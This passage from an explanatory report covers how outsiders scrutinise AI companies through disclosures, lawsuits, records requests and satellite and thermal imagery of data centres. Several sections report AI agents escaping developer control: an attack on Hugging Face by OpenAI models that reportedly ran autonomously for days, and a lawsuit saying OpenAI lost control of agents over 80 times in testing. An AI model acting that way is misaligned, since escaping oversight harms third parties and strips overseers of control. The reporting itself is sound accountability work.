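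OpenAI had also made it harder to collect such records. Since its founding, its reports to the US tax authorities had stated that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them, shortly after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations. Its spokesman Niko Felix said that since 2022 the company had followed industry practice by not distributing additional internal documents, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, which excerpts the WIRED story. The conflict-of-interest rules could have shown what power the new board had over Altman's outside investments, but WIRED could establish only that OpenAI had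 withdrawn its offer of access.

### When a promise has legal force

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little more than embarrassment. But SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so comparing two public documents can provide evidence of a violation.

The Midas Project tried this within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman wrote that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model could fully automate cyberattacks and said it was taking a precautionary approach. At the "high" level, the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.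 The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. It also said that indirect tests and its own experts' opinion indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, although OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this. Nolan (2026) reported the exchange in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Her editors revised the story the same day to move OpenAI's denial higher and make the dispute clear in the headline.

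OpenAI replied that it was allowed to release the model without the safeguards, which narrowed the dispute to what the framework meant and what the model could do. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. This seems to be its stronger point, because OpenAI announced the interpretation that permitted the launch in a document released with the model. If that clarification was a material change, SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying it also applied. On the model's autonomy, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reason for doubt, but outsiders had no better test of autonomy than OpenAI did.

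The dispute looked different in July, after the Hugging Face breach, because the models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. But these models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what it could do in February. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, also reported that several experts thought the models had reached "critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question and promised a technical report.

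Vague wording helps a company in such a dispute, but in September the Midas Project found a promise that was easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model for four dangers (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to place it in one of three risk tiers for each. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

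OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance. It described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project noted that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those results don't address the largest gap. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers internally without publishing them. The dispute would then be about whether the framework also committed it to making them public.

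The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53. In February it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the court may never decide whether the Midas Project interpreted the frameworks correctly.

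Bonta's lawyers nevertheless used the same kind of comparison. They allege that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. They also allege that it failed to follow its own internal policies. Unlike the Midas Project, they could issue subpoenas, and they say OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But they complain that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it would keep working with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

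SB 53 may also encourage weaker promises. Companies write their own frameworks, and Johnston told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that expects campaigners to check every sentence of its framework has a reason to make fewer firm promises.

### What companies tell officials

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask a public body for documents it holds. These laws do not usually cover a company's own files, but a reporter can use them to get papers the company sent to officials and notes officials took at meetings. The reporter can then compare the company's private requests with its public position.

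In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Billy Perrigo of TIME (2023) used European Commission records to show what OpenAI had asked for while lawmakers were drafting the EU AI Act. He published the article while OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its output could falsely appear to be authentic and made by a person.

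TIME published the white paper in full, so readers could judge the headline against it. The documents establish what OpenAI requested, but not that OpenAI was insincere about regulation, since a company can want a law and still dislike one of its categories. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The records are weaker evidence that OpenAI influenced the law. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment, and Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to lighten the burden on general-purpose systems, and the papers don't show how much of the effect was OpenAI's. Fortune reported that in August 2026 OpenAI called for a stronger version of a different law, SB 53, which it had lobbied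 against the year before. An expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

Records requests can take a long time. In April 2023 a campaigner asked the European Commission's trade department for all its documents on the proposed AI Act, and had received no reply by June. The Commission granted wider access, citing the passage of time, only after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry. Documents released after lawmakers have voted can't inform the vote, though they can still correct the historical record.

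### Exhibits from Musk v. OpenAI

Lawsuits can uncover documents that a public records request would not. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial through a process called discovery. Some of these become public when lawyers attach them to filings or show them to a jury. Elon Musk, who said he had donated $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, sued the company and its leaders, alleging that they had misled him about its shift towards profit. Before the trial, the court unsealed more than 100 documents, including e-mails, text messages and diary entries, according to Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails*.

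Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, kept a diary that outsiders did not know about until January 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, thought it would probably be a major problem for the defendants. Atkins (2026) reported in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that jurors at the trial in May saw that Brockman had asked himself "What will take me to $1B?" only days after he told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

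No compilation of public statements could have included that entry. Brockman wrote it for himself at the time, so it is good evidence that he was thinking about personal wealth, but it does not prove that he had already decided to break his word to Musk. A diary records passing thoughts as well as decisions, and Musk's lawyers had an interest in quoting the most damaging lines. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI gave its own account of passages they had quoted and accused Musk of omitting the context. Readers could compare the two versions only because the diary pages had become public.

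The exhibits were useful to outsiders whoever won. The Verge kept a running, annotated list of them, starting with documents such as a 2015 e-mail in which Altman set out a five-part plan to Musk. By mid-June the court had thrown out Musk's claims, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The documents are still genuine and some of Musk's factual allegations may be true, but the dismissal means that nobody should cite the diary as proof that OpenAI defrauded him. Discovery also reflects the plaintiff's interests. Musk's case concerned the company's structure and its founders' intentions, so it was a poor way to learn how OpenAI tested its models.

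### A thousandfold error

A genuine official document can be public and still be wrong. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI and its industry, the journalist Karen Hao described a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district near Santiago in Chile. She wrote that it could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population consumed (WIRED, 2025), but the true ratio by her own method was about one.

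Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism organisation in Washington, found the mistake. He divided the book's figure for the city's water use by its roughly 88,000 residents and got about 0.2 litres per person per day, according to the Engineering Ethics Blog (2026). That is less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. Hao had read figures in cubic metres as litres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. The correct unit gives about 160 litres per person per day.

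Masley and Hao give slightly different accounts of what caused the error. Masley wrote that Hao had asked for litres but received figures with no unit. Hao (2025) later published an image of a Chilean government document that labelled the figures "litros de agua" (litres of water). The image supports her explanation that the document was wrong. She took full responsibility and accepted that checking its numbers would have caught the error.

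Hao publicly acknowledged the error in November 2025 and set out the correction in December, crediting Masley and showing her arithmetic. Google's environmental report to the Chilean government gave a possible draw of 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Residents of Cerrillos used 5,097,946,720 litres in 2019. The first figure is 1.045 times the second, so she now writes that the data centre could use more water than the whole population.

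At the same time, she corrected a passage that said AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The estimate was for water withdrawn, some of which returns to its source. Water counts as consumed only if it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates.

Masley and Hao still disagreed about the data centre. Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* estimates that it would use about 0.22 times as much water as the city, roughly a fifth of Hao's corrected ratio. Hao's figure of 169 litres a second was the most Google would have been allowed to draw, and critics wanted her to discount it because data centres may draw less than their limit. She answered that there was no scientific consensus on the right discount for an unbuilt site, and that operators can ask for more later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48% increase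 for three data centres in Spain. Her wording, "could use", fits a maximum, but it would be wrong to quote the figure as what the data centre would actually use.

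## Estimating computing capacity from satellite images and permits

A permit limits what a data centre may use, which is why Hao and Masley could disagree about Google's unbuilt site in Cerrillos. Once construction starts, satellite images show what the owner has installed. Researchers now combine permits and images to estimate AI developers' computing capacity, which the companies seldom disclose in full. Capacity limits how large a model a developer can train and how many users it can serve, and it is one of the few aspects of AI development that outsiders can measure.

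The most detailed public collection of such estimates is the Frontier Data Centers Hub, run by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced it on 4 November 2025 with 13 large sites in the United States. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The 13 sites together held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By December 2026 the hub covered 99 sites in several countries. These facilities could draw 20.4 gigawatts (GW), almost twice New York City's peak demand, including 15.7 GW for computing equipment.

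Epoch estimated that the Hub then covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch has to infer the world total from chip sales. In September, the estimate had been 44% with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers only two sites, Khazna's data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. It gives more detail than Epoch on how to interpret the images. It is not an independent test of Epoch's method, because its author had worked on the Hub as a fellow and used information the project had collected.

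### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a data centre from written sources before they look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases as starting points. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They then searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

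From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. To tell them apart, Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These signs vary between countries, and operators in China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, may put the substation indoors.

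The researchers then arrange images of the site by date. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images at ten-metre resolution, enough to show when a builder clears land or finishes a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and a recent image that sharp can cost several thousand dollars.

Epoch AI looks for signs of activity at data centres because a finished exterior does not prove that the computers inside are running. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) judged that buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia were operational, based partly on coloured smears over the cooling fans in satellite images. A satellite camera can record each colour at a slightly different instant, so only a turning fan leaves a smear. The report also noted water vapour above one building's cooling towers and cars parked outside another. A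 moving fan shows that the cooling system is on, but not how many chips it is cooling.

Permits add details that images cannot show, including plans for buildings that don't exist yet. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the owner, the address and blueprints. The generators are often large enough to cover the site's peak demand, so their total capacity provides a second estimate of that demand. This works less well for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have backup for much less than their peak demand. Permits also go out of date when the company changes its plans, and many local governments, especially outside the United States, do not put them online.

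### From cooling equipment to chips and cost

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove, so the size of the cooling system is a guide to how much power the computers use. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain says that the team focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about power, and that it can estimate computing capacity and cost once it knows the power.

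Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up. The rest is arithmetic:

- IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
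- H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

IT power is the maximum that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's maximum power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. The server overhead covers the other components in a server, such as memory, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the servers. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch sets these at 1.53 and 1.14. The number in the last formula is the H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations per second.

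Epoch often does not know which chips a building contains. In those cases, it uses its separate estimates of chip ownership and assumes that the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier. When a company has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch estimates power from chips instead of chips from power, which it considers more reliable. To estimate cost, it multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works.

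Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) has enough detail to follow the calculation at one campus in Texas. OpenAI uses the site, Oracle owns the chips, and the developer Crusoe reported an IT power of 103 megawatts (MW) for each of its eight buildings. Nvidia rates a GB200 chip at about 1.2 kilowatts. With the overheads, each chip accounts for 1.2 × 1.53 × 1.14, or about 2.1 kilowatts, so a building can hold roughly 49,000 chips. Epoch thinks the first building has about 50,000. Each chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, so 49,000 of them equal about 124,000 H100s. Epoch gives 127,000. The building's cost comes to 0.103 × $38 billion, or $3.9 billion.

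Researchers who take the name "GB200" literally can overestimate computing capacity by a factor of two. The name strictly refers to a module with two AI processors, but companies that announce 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 processors.

Epoch dated the opening of each building as follows:

| Buildings in operation | Estimated date | Main evidence for the date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost |
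|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | Image of a finished building with neatly parked cars; Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| 1–2 | 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a Texas regulatory filing, consistent with images | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| 1–4 | 23 May 2026 | Buildings looked complete in March, but Oracle said in April that only 200 MW was operational | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
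| 1–6 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle's statement on an earnings call | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| 1–8 | 1 November 2026 | Extrapolation from the pace of Building 3 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

The May entry shows how images can mislead about when capacity starts running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished on 24 March, and without Oracle's remark a month later, an analyst might have counted 206 MW that was not yet running.

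### How large the errors can be

Abilene is an easy case because the companies disclosed so much. At other sites, Epoch may have only the cooling equipment to work from, and a cooling unit's actual capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. If the 103 MW for one Abilene building had come from the cooling model alone, the true figure could be from about 52 to 206 MW. Applying the other formulas to that range would give 64,000 to 254,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $2 billion to $7.8 billion.

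Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. It estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the same building, that gives a range of 74 to 144 MW, or about 91,000 to 178,000 H100-equivalents. Adding up many sites cancels some of this error, but not errors that the sites share. If the model overestimates the capacity of a common type of chiller, its estimate for every site that has one will be too high.

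Converting power to chips adds another source of error, because newer chips do far more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists three buildings with 79 MW of IT power each. The first, which opened in 2024, provides about 40,000 H100-equivalents, while the third, which opened in June 2026, provides about 111,000. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chip could misestimate the computing capacity by a factor of almost three. Chip efficiency also matters when comparing sites in different countries. Epoch estimated that Horinger had 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Horinger contains Huawei's less efficient chips.

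Epoch has tested the cooling model against documents where it could. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, for every three gallons a minute, which gives a capacity of 211.7 MW.

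The match is impressive, but it tests only the first step. Epoch credits each Omaha building with 79 MW of IT power, well under half its cooling capacity. The cooling overhead is much too small to explain that gap, so presumably Epoch had other evidence or treated much of the cooling as spare. Someone who knew only the cooling capacity would have overestimated the IT power.

In the two cases where Epoch learned a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference, such as a chip count, its model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value. Epoch acknowledges that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model, partly on these same reference data, so errors at new sites may well be larger. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled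 condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

### Checks against company statements and later events

Colossus 2 provided a better test. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that an image from 8 September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) had counted 119 in an image from 22 August and also estimated roughly 200 MW, or about 110,000 GB200 chips. They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip and data-centre industries.

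SpaceX, which now owns the site, later described this first cluster in its filing for a public share offering. The filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch takes that phrase to mean the power of the servers alone, which makes the IT power 210 × 1.14, or 239 MW. On that interpretation, the estimate from counting chillers was about 16% too low, well within the stated error. The builders may also have added chillers between September and the cluster's start in October.

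Elon Musk had posted about the site on X before either estimate appeared in public, so this was not a blind test. The early Hub entry that 404 Media quoted relied on his posts as well as the images for its figure of 110,000 chips. The number of chips may therefore not be independent of Musk's statements, although the chiller counts are.

In January 2026, Musk was presenting Colossus 2 as a one-gigawatt facility with 550,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch's finding, based on satellite images, that the site had only 350 MW of cooling, too little to run that many chips at full power even in winter. Epoch allows for an error of up to a factor of two, but even twice 350 MW is well short of a gigawatt. Epoch expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. It later estimated 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW by mid-June.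 With cooling and other overheads, the June figure comes to more than 1 GW, so the forecast was about right.

Epoch's forecasts at the Hub's launch were somewhat too early. Epoch had expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. Six sources gave figures for Abilene's facility power ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch used 147 MW. At that rate, the six buildings that were open in September drew at most 882 MW, and the campus passed 1 GW only when the last two opened, which Epoch estimates happened in November.

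Oracle's figures for Abilene match the Hub's, but the match is little evidence about the cooling model. On its September earnings call, Oracle said that six buildings with 618 MW were ready, exactly six times Epoch's figure of 103 MW per building. But Epoch's figure came from Crusoe, which is working on the same campus as Oracle, so the match shows that the two companies agree.

Images are more decisive when a company says it has finished something. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and the metal framework was only nearing completion around August. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the press release was optimistic or timed to make progress look faster than it was, though it acknowledged that Khazna might have meant something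 else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised in October 2024 that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it did not expect to complete the "initial project phase" until December 2026.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe a similar case in New Jersey, where the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. In September 2025 an executive said that a 50 MW building was about to be ready. On 15 December the chillers for half of it were still missing. An analyst can reject such a claim without modeling fan sizes, because a building cannot run AI chips at full load without cooling.

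### The commercial alternative

SemiAnalysis sells its estimates to cloud companies, equipment makers and investors, whereas Epoch publishes its figures and formulas for anyone to reuse. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* advertises coverage of more than 6,000 facilities and 200 companies from 2017 to 2032, about 60 times as many sites as the Hub. The firm uses much the same evidence as Epoch, plus property records, utility filings and freedom-of-information requests, and has trained software to measure construction in satellite images. It also estimates, building by building, how much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity goes to training and how much to serving users, which Epoch rarely attempts.

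The public cannot check most of this. Customers who bet large sums on the model have reason to notice its mistakes but not to publish them. A smaller dataset with visible calculations is usually more useful to reporters and campaigners, because they can show readers how they got a number and correct it if it is wrong.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch have disagreed about which site is the largest. *Data Centers 2026* (2026), from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, compared their rankings at the start of that year. SemiAnalysis ranked Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, fourth. Epoch listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt.

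Most of the difference comes from what SemiAnalysis and Epoch each count as one site. SemiAnalysis ranked groups of campuses linked by a fast network so that a company can train one model across all of them. Its Omaha cluster includes Council Bluffs, in neighbouring Iowa. Epoch counts buildings as one data centre only if they share an owner or operator and are close together, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres. Its separate entry for Google's Omaha site shows just 158 MW operating at the time. SemiAnalysis's definition is better for judging how large a model Google could train, and Epoch's for judging the demand on a local power grid.

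Even under a single definition, the ranking changes easily. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first in early November at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. A few weeks later, Epoch ranked Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW. The November gap was under 10%, far less than the typical error in these estimates, so a news story about "the world's largest AI data centre" could easily have been wrong on the day it appeared.

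Knuhtsen and colleagues also criticised rival trackers that rely on announcements. Bloomberg had reported, citing the research firm Sightline Climate, that developers expected to open about 12 GW of US capacity in 2026 but had only about 5 GW under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. It has a commercial interest in discrediting cheaper datasets and did not publish its own in full. Its general point still holds, since developers can announce and cancel a project without ever starting construction. For example, the developer of Data City, a planned 5 GW campus, promised 300 MW in 2026, but SemiAnalysis found no sign of construction in satellite images.

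### What the Hub misses

Epoch's starting points favour sites that someone has already noticed. In the United States, Epoch generally includes a site only if it expects the site to reach about 100 MW of IT power on completion, and it mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Fifty smaller sites of 20 MW each would match the capacity of a gigawatt campus. They are harder to recognise because an operator can put one in an existing office or industrial building with none of the usual equipment around it.

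The method also doesn't work for some large buildings. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, and the cooling model does not cover this design. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack of servers.

Coverage is thinnest where companies and officials publish the least. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, counted only three Chinese sites among the 86 then in Epoch's Hub. It attributes the low count to the limits of open-source verification and warns against reading it as a guide to where companies are building.

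### Can anyone hide a very large data centre?

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that gigawatt-scale sites are very hard to keep secret because they have to release their heat outdoors, through equipment that satellites can photograph. Building one also takes thousands of people from several organisations. The Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch concludes that the popular comparison between AI development and the secret Manhattan Project is "somewhat inapt".

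The point about heat is much stronger than the one about workers. The Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the government kept most of them from knowing what the plant was making. A government today could try to hide the purpose of a data centre in the same way, even if everyone can see the building.

Visible equipment also helps only if someone looks in the right place. The Federation of American Scientists warns that large data centres may be too generic for analysts to find unless they already know the rough location, and it considers automated detection mostly conceptual for now. Nobody can tell from Epoch's record how many sites have been missed, because it includes only those Epoch found. Most of the American companies in the Hub were also announcing their projects to investors, so they had little reason to hide them.

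A determined builder could make a data centre harder to spot. Epoch mentions in a footnote that a data centre could pour its hot water into a river, which US law regulates but another government might allow. That would remove some of the most recognisable equipment. A builder could also spread the chips over many small, linked sites. In late 2025 Epoch thought companies would probably not need to split up training for two years, because single sites were growing fast enough. But that forecast concerns companies that want to train efficiently, and someone who wanted to avoid notice might split the work despite the lost efficiency.

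A gigawatt campus of the present design would be hard to conceal from a government that was watching, because it takes between one and 3.6 years to build, by Epoch's figures. The argument is much weaker if the same capacity is spread across fifty ordinary buildings.

### What happens inside

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no image shows the chips, but maintains that images can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's results support both positions. Its best estimates use information from companies or permits to fill in what the images don't show.

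A data centre's capacity also differs from how much of it is used. Epoch estimates that average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of the maximum. The owner of a data centre also may not be its user. The Hub lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business as users of Colossus 2, but this information comes from announcements, and it marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a separate project, started in September 2026, to estimate how much capacity five leading developers use.

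A building used to train a new model looks the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. Satellite images also don't show how the developer tests a model, who can access its weights or whether anyone monitors its agents. If OpenAI had run its July 2026 hacking test in a building that Epoch photographed that day, the image would have shown the chillers but no sign of the test.

### Satellite images and international agreements

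These limits matter most to governments that might one day agree to restrict AI development and would need to verify each other's compliance. The Federation of American Scientists recommends using satellite images alongside other verification methods. It cites as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a team that analyses such images as part of its nuclear safeguards. The federation considers the images particularly useful for monitoring countries that disclose little, and names China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as examples.

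How much the images could verify would depend on what the agreement limited. A ban on new gigawatt-scale sites would be relatively easy to check, since construction is slow and visible. A cap on capacity would be harder to enforce. If an agreement allowed 500 MW of IT power at a site and analysts estimated 600 MW, with a possible error of a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be as low as about 430 MW. The estimate would justify requesting an inspection but would not prove a violation. A cap in H100-equivalents would be harder still, because analysts would also need to know which chips were inside. Images could not verify a limit on training, since an operator can switch the same chips from serving users to training a model without changing anything outdoors.

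Heat sensors might help show whether a site is running. The Federation of American Scientists suggests further research with thermal images and points to HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026. Each pixel in its images covers as little as 3.5 metres, which is probably fine enough to distinguish the heat of individual buildings. The images could reveal that a data centre was running when its owner had declared it idle, but not what it was computing.

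## Aerial and thermal photographs of xAI's gas turbines

In April 2025, campaigners in Memphis used a thermal camera on an aircraft to count the gas turbines xAI was running at its first Colossus data centre. The turbines burn natural gas to generate electricity and give off nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. xAI wanted them because the site needed far more power than the grid could supply at first. DatacenterDynamics reported an initial grid connection of 8 MW for a 150 MW data centre.

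### Counting the turbines in Memphis

The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced the data centre in June 2024. Some city council members told NPR (2024) that they had learned of it only that day or the night before. Residents soon noticed rows of turbines at the site. On 1 August, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that brings environmental lawsuits, asked the county health department for any permits, and the department found none. SELC gives these dates in its timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The department considered a permit unnecessary because the turbines were temporary, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*.

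Counts from that summer were rough. SELC thought there were 18 turbines, while *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gives 16. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15, which readers of the application could have mistaken for the total. In April SELC published aerial photographs that showed 35. SouthWings, a nonprofit that flies environmental groups over sites they want to inspect, provided the flight. DatacenterDynamics reported that xAI had more than double the number it was permitted to operate, but xAI had no permit at that point, only an application.

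The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said days later that just 15 of the 35 turbines were running. An ordinary photograph could not test this, so SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which detects infrared and can distinguish the hot exhaust stack of a running turbine from the cooler stack of an idle one. The images showed 33 turbines giving off heat, according to a Guardian report that Willison summarised. Young had spoken earlier that month, so both counts could be right, but only if xAI had started 18 more turbines shortly before a public hearing on its permit. SELC says Young was speaking for xAI, so the mistake may have started with the company.

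At the hearing on 25 April, xAI's Brent Mayo read a statement predicting more than $100 million in tax revenue by the following year, Fortune (2025) reported. In early May the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would remove the temporary turbines over two months because a new substation now supplied 150 MW. About half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready in the autumn and then serve as backup, according to the chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*.

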